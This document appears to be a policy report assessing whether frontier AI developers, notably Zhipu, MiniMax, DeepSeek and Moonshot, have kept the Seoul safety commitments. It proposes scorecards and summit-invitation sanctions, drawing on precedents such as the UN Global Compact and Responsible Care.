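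It is easy to overlook the date of the evidence behind a grade. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, and its grade for Zhipu is based on the model GLM-5. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, so the grade was already one model out of date when the institute published it in July.

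Officials can also score a company that did not sign the Seoul Commitments on the commitments it did sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba, for example, signed the Chinese AI Safety Commitments. The revised version, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, asks each company to "designate a leader responsible for AI security and safety", so an official could ask DeepSeek who that leader is.

### What happened when researchers scored the White House pledges

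In the closest precedent, sixteen companies, none of them Chinese, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as red-teaming, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on their original wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether a company stores the weights securely, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

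A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports, outside analysis and anything published after 31 December 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They had a detailed rubric but agreed on only 363, or about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. A host should expect similar disputes and have at least two people score each company.

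The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3 per cent. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69 per cent, compared with about 45 per cent for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspected that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, a high score partly reflects what a company would have done anyway, and a host could not take it as proof that the pledge had changed anything.

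Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The paper's summary gives an average of 17 per cent, with eleven companies at zero, but its table gives 23 per cent. The difference comes from Palantir, which has zero in the text and full marks in the table. The average covers only sixteen companies and three indicators, so this one inconsistent entry moves it by six points.

Low marks for security are also hard to interpret. A zero could mean that a company has poor security, or that it sensibly withholds details of its defences that may help people trying to steal from it. The average mark for content labelling was high, at 92 per cent, partly because companies with no audio or image models received full marks for labelling the output of such models. A host's scorecard therefore needs entries for "unknown" and "does not apply" as well as yes and no.

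The researchers sometimes rejected a company's account of its own record. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the promise called for sharing beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws but didn't say that these covered its AI systems. A company's reply is useful, but officials still have to compare it with the promise. Anthropic keeps a web page that lists each of its commitments beside what it has done, and a host could save officials much of the searching by asking every company for a similar page.

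Scoring companies from public documents alone mostly measures how much they disclose. This was a serious limitation for the White House commitments, because only one of the eight was a promise to report publicly. It matters less for the Seoul Commitments, because in the text AGORA reproduces, signatories agreed to demonstrate their compliance "by publishing a safety framework", so a company that has done the work but published nothing has still broken that promise.

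### Which signatories have published a framework

Zhang and colleagues, in their study of Chinese safety policy, found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. In total, eight of the twenty signatories had not published one. Five of those eight, including the French company Mistral, are not Chinese, so a host could not fairly treat the failure as peculiar to China. They also counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. This equals the number of signatories that had complied, which suggests that no company outside the Seoul list had published one by then.

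In the spring of 2026, Zhipu answered a Future of Life Institute survey by choosing the option "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". That was about two years after it signed the commitments in Seoul and more than a year after the deadline. Zhipu is not known to have published a framework since.

Whether MiniMax and 01.AI have kept their commitments as of late 2026 is less certain, because the institute graded neither company. An official checking MiniMax should start with the sustainability pages of its annual report. 01.AI could argue that it no longer builds frontier models, but it would still have to explain why it signed in February 2025 and published nothing.

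Among the companies that never signed, Alibaba and DeepSeek had no public framework in June 2026, and none is known from Tencent or Moonshot. These companies have not broken a promise, but a host that required a framework for a seat would have to treat them the same way as Zhipu.

### What independent raters found

The Future of Life Institute had seven outside experts grade the companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts graded each company against fixed standards rather than against the other companies, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades. The table compares the three Chinese companies with three others.

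| Company | Signed at Seoul | Framework published | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Overall (score out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| Zhipu | Yes | No | F | D- | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | F | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D- | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F | F (0.33) |

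Zhipu signed at Seoul and Alibaba did not, yet their overall scores differ by one hundredth of a point. The experts gave both companies a little credit for having dedicated safety teams, and judged that their grades owed more to Chinese regulation than to their own initiative. Zhipu, which cited the index in its prospectus, has since fallen from D to D-, and DeepSeek from D to F.

A Chinese company might object that an American campaign group is a poor judge of its conduct. The institute tried to address this by giving the experts a summary of Chinese rules, and the panel included Yi Zeng, the Chinese scientist who had chaired a round table at Bletchley. But it could not verify what companies told it and relied mainly on what they chose to publish. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral had not answered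 the survey. These companies' grades may be lower than their conduct deserves, though each had the chance to correct this by responding.

The research firm SemiAnalysis used a simpler method: it counted published safety test results. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm examined 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 by nine Chinese companies, including Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek. It could match published safety results to only 31 models, and nine of those had a result published by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

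The figure of 3.6 per cent is not a compliance rate. The count began three years before the Seoul summit and gave every release the same weight, while the commitments apply only to the most advanced models. Most of the nine companies never signed, and any of them may have run tests privately. A survey by Concordia AI, which Zhang and colleagues cite, counted developers rather than models and found a better, though still poor, record, with three of thirteen developers in China having published results of risk evaluations.

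### Frameworks that companies do not follow

A host that checks only whether a framework exists will miss later changes to it. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate, saying that one company could not solve the problem alone. The Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened such promises, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. All four would pass the host's check because they have published frameworks.

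It is arguable whether the American companies have broken the Seoul Commitments. The text lets signatories revise their approach, but the promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous has no exception for competition. A summit host should ask the American companies about this before it examines the Chinese ones. Otherwise, Zhipu can reasonably ask why it should publish a promise that others have been taking back.

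xAI's framework has a different weakness. It allows that the expected benefits of releasing a model may outweigh a risk that a test has identified, and it doesn't say who makes the decision. One of the experts called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". An official would have to read the whole document to discover this.

Outsiders also know little about whether companies follow the frameworks they have. By their own assessments in the survey, Google DeepMind had fully implemented its framework, Anthropic and Meta had substantially implemented theirs, and OpenAI was in the process of implementing its own. Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures. A host could ask every company with a framework for its latest such review and record which companies have none.

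### Evidence that stays in China

Some Chinese companies may be doing more than foreigners can see. Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it has a written policy of notifying a regulator promptly if tests show that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. The policy does not require Zhipu to tell the public. The institute's question defined the threshold as a level of risk that bars release under the company's own safety framework. So either Zhipu has a limit that it has not published, or it picked the answer closest to its practice. A foreign official cannot tell which, but could ask to see the limit.

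Zhipu also said that it has an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, but that it has not published the plan because the field is changing quickly and much remains uncertain. Under the Seoul text, companies are expected to revise their frameworks as the science develops, so this uncertainty is a fair reason for caution but doesn't excuse the missing framework. DeepSeek has reportedly tested for self-replication and hacking, but nobody outside the company has seen the tests, so they likewise don't count under a rule based on public evidence.

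A host could accept confidential evidence, but only from a source it has reason to trust. A letter from a Chinese regulator confirming that Zhipu had passed its security assessment would show that Zhipu obeyed Chinese law, but it would reveal little about biological weapons or loss of control, which are a minor part of the binding Chinese rules. A summary of the tests and results, with the dangerous details removed, would be more useful, and the company could write one without handing over the model.

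Language barriers cause avoidable mistakes in these checks. Wang and colleagues supplemented their reading with automated searches worded in English, which suited the companies they studied but could easily miss a test report in Chinese. They also counted only a company's own documents, which would exclude the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's tests of Chinese code-writing models. A host should accept documents in English or Chinese, count published tests by outsiders, and employ people who read Chinese.

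### Models that nobody can recall

The most important tests of an open-weight model are those a company runs before release. CAISI finished assessing Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the model became available for anyone to download. CAISI judged that it had probably been the most capable open-weight model at its release. If the assessment had revealed a serious danger, Zhipu could have stopped offering the model but could not have retrieved the copies people had already downloaded.

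This limits the value of some safeguards that look good on a scorecard. Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it can return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within twelve hours and had tested this in the past year. It also reported an emergency drill and a 24-hour line to government agencies. These measures would help with models running on Zhipu's own computers, but not with a copy of GLM-5.2 that someone else has downloaded and is running on theirs.

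Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. As the gap narrows, testing a model after release becomes a worse substitute for testing it before. A summit host should therefore score pre-release testing separately and give no credit for results published after the weights.

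### Moonshot's safety work without a pledge

In October 2026 Moonshot, which has not signed the Seoul Commitments, announced that it had deliberately reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing the weights. It had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Many signatories have made no such announcement. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) linked Moonshot's decision to growing concern that more autonomous AI could make cyberattacks worse.

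Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that cutting the model's hacking skills lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Moonshot gave up some ability that it could have sold, but still released a model far better at hacking than its previous one, which had scored 33 per cent.

The method suits an open-weight model. If a company only trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, someone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. It is harder to teach the model knowledge it never learned, although a skilled attacker with enough data and computing power could probably teach it some.

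Outsiders can check only part of Moonshot's claim to have reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) praised the company's frank account of how it measured and reduced that ability, but pointed out that the announcement was a launch post rather than a technical report. At the time, nobody outside the company could test the figures. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November, and anyone who has them can try to reproduce the 81 per cent figure. To confirm the size of the reduction, they would also need the version that scored 90.5, which Moonshot has apparently not released.

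An official looking for safety evidence would also be unlikely to check Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Its description advertises coding, 3D modelling and financial research but does not mention the reduction in hacking ability. A search limited to documents labelled as safety policies would have missed the post.

Moonshot's account lacks a limit fixed in advance, which the Seoul text requires. Moonshot may have had a figure in mind, but none is public, so readers cannot judge whether 81 per cent was low enough by the company's own standard to release the model. Moonshot still deserves credit for the reduction, and a host that ignored it because the company had signed nothing would be rewarding companies for signing commitments rather than for what they do.

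### A scorecard for four companies

The scorecard below applies these lessons to two signatories and two companies that have not signed, using five questions based on the Seoul text. A company gets 1 point for clear public evidence, ½ for partial evidence, and 0 if none has been found. A question mark means too little is known to give a score, so the total becomes a range.

| Question | Zhipu | MiniMax | DeepSeek | Moonshot |
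|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed at Seoul (not scored) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Has it published a safety framework? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has it published a limit on severe risk? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did it publish severe-risk tests of a recent leading model before releasing the weights? | 0 | ? | 0 | ½ |
| Has it shown that staff work on safety? | ½ | ? | 0 | ? |
| Does it report on how it keeps its promises? | ½ | ? | 0 | ? |
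| **Total out of 5** | **1** | **0 to 3** | **0** | **½ to 2½** |
| Date of main evidence | June 2026 | December 2025 | June 2026 | October 2026 |

Zhipu receives half a point for staff because it reported a safety centre with, by its own count, more than ten technical employees. The team works on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from bypassing safeguards, rather than specifically on severe risks. Zhipu receives its other half point for answering the survey and admitting that it had no framework. Moonshot receives half a point for testing for one severe risk, hacking, and publishing the result before releasing the model weights.

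DeepSeek's score of zero could change quickly. If DeepSeek published the tests it has reportedly run, it would earn at least half a point, provided they covered a model whose weights it had not yet released. MiniMax's range is wide because no independent rater has examined the company closely, and its two zeros rest on older evidence than Zhipu's, so it might be doing better or worse than Zhipu.

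Summit invitations should not depend on the total scores. Zhipu scores one point more than DeepSeek largely because it answered a questionnaire, which is good evidence that it is more open but doesn't do much to show that its models are safer. If the condition for an invitation is a published framework with limits, only the first two scored rows matter, and all four companies fail.

Before publishing such a card, a host would send it to each company with one specific request. It could ask Zhipu for the threshold that its survey answer implies, MiniMax for any framework it has issued in Chinese, DeepSeek for a summary of its unpublished tests, and Moonshot for the hacking score that would have stopped the release of K3.1 Pro. The Future of Life Institute allowed about six weeks between sending out its survey and its cutoff for evidence. That should be long enough for a company to find a document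 it already has, but not to write a good framework from scratch.

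## Withholding a seat from a company that breaks its word

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul Commitments, but none of them is known to have published a safety framework. If a summit host confirms that they haven't, it has to respond somehow, or other companies will conclude that they can break the promise without consequences.

### From private notice to readmission

The host can start gently, get tougher if the company does nothing, and leave it a way back.

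| Step | What happens to the company | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Private notice | It receives a letter listing each question it failed and the evidence | The current host, advised by independent reviewers |
| Deadline | It has six weeks to correct a mistake or supply a missing document | The current host, which announces the period beforehand |
| Public listing | A dated note of what is missing appears beside its name on the list of signatories | The British government, which keeps the list |
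| Lesser seat | It may attend the technical safety session but not the round table with ministers on business | The current host |
| No invitation | It gets no company seat at the following summit | The next host |
| Readmission | It regains its seat after publishing what was missing | Whichever government is host by then |

The first letter should be private because the host may be wrong. MiniMax, for example, may have published a framework in Chinese that the reviewers missed. The later public note should state a plain fact, such as "no safety framework published by 15 April 2027", because a verdict like "unsafe" would start an argument the host could not settle.

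Only serious misconduct, such as submitting false test results or ignoring two hosts in a row, would justify shutting a company out of the technical session as well.

There is time for at most the first four steps before the Geneva summit. If frameworks are due in April, a notice sent at the end of that month would expire around 11 June, ten days before the summit opens. The United Arab Emirates, which hosts the summit after Geneva, would make any decision to withhold an invitation.

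Nothing obliges the Emirati government to act on a Swiss finding. The series has only an ad hoc secretariat, so no office passes records from one summit to the next. The British government could do part of that job. Before Geneva, the Swiss and Emirati governments could also exchange letters in which the Emiratis agree to start from the Swiss findings and publicly explain any departure from them. Neither government has proposed this. Independent reviewers would matter more in the second year, because two Emirati developers signed at Seoul and their own government should not score them.

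### A scheme that does remove members

The UN Global Compact is a voluntary scheme in which companies promise to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and must report their progress every year. Under its *Integrity Measures Policy*, the scheme lists a company as "non-communicating" on its public website if the company does not report between 1 April and 31 July, and delists it if it still has not reported by 31 December. According to the scheme's *2026 Step by Step CoP Submission Guide*, companies that missed this year's deadline received the label on 1 August and will lose their membership on 1 January 2027.

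A delisted company may no longer use the scheme's name or logo, and the website gives the reason for its removal. The UN Global Compact's *Non-business application handbook* also explains how to return. The chief executive writes to the UN Secretary-General, explaining the removal and what the company has put right, and the company submits a valid report. After serious wrongdoing, the office generally recommends waiting at least three years.

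The office is much more careful with allegations of misconduct than with missing reports. It asks the accused company for written comments and gives it two months to respond before the office may label it "non-communicating." The office delists a company for the abuse itself only as a last resort, after the company has admitted the abuse or a court or similar body has found it guilty. A summit host could copy this distinction by acting almost automatically when a framework is missing and more carefully when someone alleges misconduct. However, no court exists to decide an allegation that a company released a model above its own threshold.

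The scheme does carry out its threat to expel companies. The UN Global Compact (2015) announced that it had expelled 657 companies in 2014. The 372 it expelled in the second half of that year were about 10 per cent of the participants due to report in those months. Even so, more companies were joining than it was expelling. The UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* listed 20,587 participants in April 2026, including non-business bodies and participants that had withdrawn or merged. An earlier version, which counted only failures to report, listed 16,095.

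Most of those removals were probably easy. *Which Firms Leave Multi-stakeholder Initiatives?*, a study of 15,853 business participants between 2000 and 2015, found that small and medium-sized companies were more likely to leave than larger, publicly traded ones. Few people notice when a scheme with thousands of members drops a small consultancy. But a summit's closed session has a few dozen companies at most, and journalists would notice a missing company.

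Investors seem to care about the warning label. *The Penalization of Non-Communicating UN Global Compact's Companies by Investors* examined share prices over five trading days around the date a company failed to report and received the label. On average, the companies lost 1.6 per cent relative to their expected return. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $160 million. The result does not establish that the companies then behaved better. A fall of that size would also be hard to detect in a stock as volatile as MiniMax's.

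Few companies have changed after a richer institution excluded them. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, excluded 189 companies on ethical grounds between 2004 and 2021. Berle, He and Ødegaard (2025) found in *The stock market and corporate consequences of the ethical exclusions* that share prices dipped for a day and then recovered, and that only 14 per cent of the companies changed enough for the fund to readmit them. But 123 of the 189 had been excluded for what they sold, such as coal, weapons or tobacco, so many would have had to give up a line of business, whereas Zhipu would only have to write and publish a document.

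According to a 2006 release on CSRwire, the Global Compact barred companies listed as "inactive" from taking part in its events, a penalty very close to losing a summit seat. It is unknown how much this mattered to the companies.

### A scheme with no real sanction

American chemical manufacturers created Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands and public opinion of the industry collapsed. Every member of their trade association had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no required level of pollution cuts. Companies assessed themselves each year and submitted the results, signed by the chief executive. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's stated policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had expelled nobody.

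King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cleaned up faster than other companies. They used official emissions reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 American chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more. A firm improved if its score fell from one year to the next.

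Dirtier firms were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, largely because few firms joined or left during the period. The safest reading is that membership showed no sign of helping. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could easily have advertised real progress that the scheme did not cause.

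Later studies of these early years found that membership had mixed effects. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that it raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that it reduced accidents, by 2.99 per 100 plants a year using one method and 0.66 using another. The effects differed possibly because an explosion hurts the company that causes it, while pollution mostly harms the company's neighbours. AI companies may likewise keep promises that protect their own business even if no host threatens to exclude them.

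From 2005, members needed certification from outside auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents across 1,136 plants. The auditors checked whether a company had a suitable management system, not how much it emitted. A safety framework also describes how a company manages risk, so a host that checks only whether one exists could get the same result.

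King and Lenox contrasted the chemical industry with American nuclear power, where an industry body inspected plants and could refer its findings to a government regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. A Swiss official has no comparable regulator to call about Zhipu, since the regulators with power over the company are in Beijing.

In other respects a summit host is better placed than the chemical association was, because it is an outsider and antitrust law does not restrict it as it does competitors who want to punish one another. But the host lacks comparable data. American law made chemical plants report their emissions, whereas most evidence about dangerous AI capabilities comes from companies that choose to publish it.

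### No known case of a lost seat

No company is publicly known to have lost a summit seat over safety. Alibaba was missing from the much shorter guest list at Seoul, but nobody linked the omission to its conduct. The Seoul organisers also do not appear to have turned away the developers that had reportedly broken their Bletchley promise to give early access to models. The French government invited Mistral to the G7 lunch in June 2026, although Mistral had published no framework.

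Hosts do not publish the names of companies they decide not to invite, so a host may have quietly dropped one. That would have been little use as a sanction, because the company would not have known what to correct and others could not have learned from its example.

### Why a host would hesitate

A government usually hosts one summit. If it turns a company away, it faces an absent guest, awkward headlines and perhaps a quarrel with the company's government that year. Mostly later hosts benefit, because companies then take the threat seriously. The Global Compact's office will still be running its scheme in ten years, so it faces the drawbacks of its own strictness and also gets the benefits.

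The host also wants high attendance, especially from the companies with the most capable models, as the French invitation to DeepSeek showed. Turning away 01.AI, which now works mainly on business applications, would be easier but would achieve little.

A host that demoted Zhipu could expect a complaint from the Chinese government, which could also send only a junior official or refuse to endorse the declaration. A host can reduce this risk by explaining the rule to Beijing months ahead and not applying it to the state delegation.

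Sending the same letter to Western companies that have no framework would help even more. But this is harder for a host whose own companies would be affected. A French president who enforced the rule would have had to demote Mistral, and the Emirati government may face a similar choice over Emirati companies.

### Anthropic as a test of equal treatment

Anthropic is a harder case than Mistral because it published a detailed framework and then withdrew an important promise from it. Its first policy, in 2023, set capability levels that would require stricter safeguards and committed the company to pause if those safeguards were not ready. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, days after the New Delhi summit.

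Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

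Observers disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it did. Williams and Freund pointed out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that a footnote in earlier versions of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The promise had therefore always been conditional, although Anthropic let people think it was binding. Williams and Freund noted that the company had kept its existing safeguards and added regular public risk reports, and they preferred an open retreat to a promise it would not have kept. They also feared that other companies would copy the retreat without the extra reporting.

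Anthropic's policy change did not itself breach the Seoul commitments, since the company announced it and gave reasons, as the text requires of any revision. But the change made a breach more likely. As Williams and Freund describe the new policy, Anthropic could publish a report concluding that the risk was unacceptably high and still release the model. On a plain reading, such a release would break the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

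Equal treatment would mean asking Anthropic and Zhipu the same questions with the same deadline. Anthropic can produce a framework with capability thresholds and some safeguards it promises to maintain whatever others do, while Zhipu cannot produce one. The host should then ask each company at what level of risk it would hold back a model even if its competitors did not. If Anthropic has no such level, the host should state that in the public list as plainly as it states that Zhipu has no framework. Reviewers would have to check the version in force, because Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026.

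A host is very unlikely to move Anthropic to a lesser seat over this. The French government invited Anthropic's executives to the G7 lunch less than four months after the change, and to President Macron's meeting on AI safety in November. If no host will demote Anthropic for lacking a firm promise to stop, none can fairly demote Zhipu for it. A host should therefore make a seat depend only on conditions it would also enforce against Anthropic, Google and Mistral. It would probably enforce a requirement to publish a framework with thresholds. At least for now, it would not enforce a promise to stop regardless of competition, so that promise belongs on the public list rather than among the conditions for a seat.

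### Naming laggards and rewarding compliance

A host that will not exclude anyone can still name the companies that have not complied. The host loses no guests by doing this and does not need the next host to agree, and the approach works the same way for Chinese and American companies.

The evidence suggests that the naming has to be public. The chemical association also relied on embarrassment, which it considered its best means of pressure, but the executives compared their records in private. King and Lenox suggested that membership could even conceal poor performance, since outsiders could not tell a diligent member from a lazy one. The list of Seoul signatories has the same defect. It includes both Zhipu and Anthropic without indicating which company published a framework. King later argued in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective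 schemes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

A note on a government web page may go unnoticed, as happened when Britain added MiniMax and 01.AI to the list. The host would have to announce it, ideally when journalists are already writing about the summit. Investors who had read about the signature in Zhipu's prospectus might then ask about the missing framework.

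The host could also give better seats to companies that comply. The Global Compact used to recognise companies that reported more fully as "Advanced", and 197 reached that level in the second half of 2014. Speaking slots at a summit are scarcer, since only a few executives can speak in front of ministers, and the host has to choose them anyway. Beijing would find it harder to object to a rule that gave those slots to companies with published frameworks than to a ban on Zhipu.

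Rewards may be weaker than penalties, however. Kappou and Oikonomou's *Is There a Gold Social Seal?* found that joining a stock index for socially responsible companies did not significantly change a company's share price, while removal was followed by losses that could reach 14 per cent after six months. The removed companies' operations were also doing worse, which may explain some of those losses. To work as a reward, a speaking slot would have to win customers directly. It might do so for Zhipu, which could use the slot to address ministers who buy national AI systems.

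## How Beijing, Washington and rival forums change what an invitation is worth

A company benefits from a speaking slot only if it uses it. In September 2026, DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly had the chance to address the UN Security Council, a more prestigious audience than most AI summits offer, but neither spoke.

### The Security Council invitation

France, which held the Security Council's rotating presidency that month, called a meeting on AI and international security for 23 September. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of the week by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

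The day before, Reuters cited two people familiar with the plans who expected DeepSeek to speak alongside American companies (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week*). One of them said DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies had received invitations, but that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, would probably not go himself and the plans could still change. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had responded to Reuters' request for comment.

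Chinese state media presented the invitation as recognition. In the Global Times, Zhang quoted Chinese experts who said it underlined the growing role of Chinese firms in global discussions of AI. The article appeared on the evening of the 23rd in Beijing, before the meeting began in New York. It also counted the meeting as the Council's second on AI, although the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’* describes an open debate on the subject a year earlier. A more cautious report from the Chinese outlet 红星新闻, *联合国安理会将讨论AI安全问题，中美AI巨头公司受邀出席* (2026), warned that the arrangements were not final.

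By then a French official had named the speakers, none of them from a Chinese company. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), published on 22 September, lists four: Yoshua Bengio, who helps lead the UN's scientific panel on AI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. Reports written after the meeting agree. Xinhua's Chinese-language report names the same four invited speakers, and Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) counts executives from three companies. DeepSeek and Moonshot may have had someone listening in the chamber, but they did not brief the Council.

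No one has publicly explained why the two companies were absent. They may have declined, Chinese officials may have advised them to decline, another Council member may have objected, or France may never have confirmed the invitations. Two weeks earlier, American security agencies had accused both companies of copying American models, but no report connects the accusation with their absence.

DeepSeek and Moonshot got some of the prestige anyway. Global Times readers learned that foreigners wanted to hear from the two companies, and neither had to tell the Council anything about how it tests its models. A summit host that wants to use prestige as a reward should therefore announce a company's name only after it has met the condition and confirmed that it is coming.

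### Who decides whether a Chinese company attends

An American visa is the least likely obstacle in this case. A DeepSeek engineer would have needed one to speak at UN headquarters, but Amodei and Delangue both spoke by video. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) mentions that Delangue's connection was poor. Unless France refused to let the Chinese companies speak by video too, a visa problem could not have kept them from speaking.

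The Chinese government's role is harder to judge because no travel ban, refusal of permission or official approval relating to this meeting has come to light. Beijing had no obvious objection to the venue. Zhang quoted a foreign ministry spokesperson who had said eight days earlier that China supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke at the meeting. Officials might still have preferred the ambassador to be the only person speaking for China.

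Earlier events give mixed evidence on how freely Chinese AI companies can act without Beijing's approval. Zhipu signed the Seoul Commitments without waiting for Beijing, but the Chinese executives who went to the AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026 travelled in a delegation with officials. Their trip makes a general ban on foreign travel for the industry unlikely, but it does not show that a leading developer could accept an invitation Beijing disliked.

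DeepSeek may not have wanted to speak, which seems at least as plausible as an official veto. It did not answer the Future of Life Institute's safety survey either, and appearing before the Council would have invited questions about tests it has not published. This explanation fits Moonshot less well, since Moonshot chose to discuss its model's hacking ability in public a month later.

The difference matters to a summit host because losing a seat cannot influence a company that would not have been allowed to use it. The invented numbers in the earlier model roughly illustrate the effect. If a company expected Beijing to let it attend only half the summits, a seat worth 10 would be worth 5 on average. With an even chance of losing the seat after a breach, the highest cost the company would bear to keep its promise would fall from 6.7 to 3.3.

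Beijing's influence could also help the host. If Chinese officials wanted a Chinese company on stage in Geneva, they might press it to publish the missing safety framework, and they have far more power over the company than the Swiss government does.

A host can learn a good deal about who is deciding by writing to the company directly, copying in the ministry, asking for a reply by a fixed date, and accepting an engineer in place of the founder. Offering a video link removes the visa problem but makes the seat less valuable, because remote participants can't meet ministers informally. The host should record separately whether a company declined, did not reply, or met the condition but did not travel. A company that publishes its framework and then fails to get permission to travel has not broken its word and should keep its place for the next summit.

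### Shanghai as an alternative

Chinese companies also have a forum where no foreign host controls the guest list. On 16 July 2026, governments signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier. In June, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, had invited every country to join, as Stan reported while the G7 was meeting without China.

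Accounts differ slightly on the number of signatories. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) gives a total of 29 countries, with Wang signing for China. ABC News' *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan, signed with China, which could make the total 30. Either way, WAICO started with about a third as many members as the New Delhi declaration had endorsements.

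WAICO is an organisation of governments, so companies cannot join it. China Daily's summary of the agreement lists its aims as international cooperation and the development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction", but mentions no commitments for companies. WAICO's value to a developer such as Zhipu would be indirect. Unlike the AI summits, WAICO will have a permanent headquarters, which should bring foreign officials to Shanghai regularly.

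The World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which opened in Shanghai the day after the signing, is a closer substitute for a summit seat. The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended, as did the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. State media counted more than 1,100 companies and 1,400 guests. China's foreign ministry, planning agency and industry ministry were among the organisers, according to Tanner and colleagues, and the programme included more than 140 forums and a high-level meeting on AI governance. In his speech, President Xi Jinping promised closer AI cooperation with regional groups in Africa, Latin America, South-East Asia and the Arab world, all places where Chinese developers want to sell.

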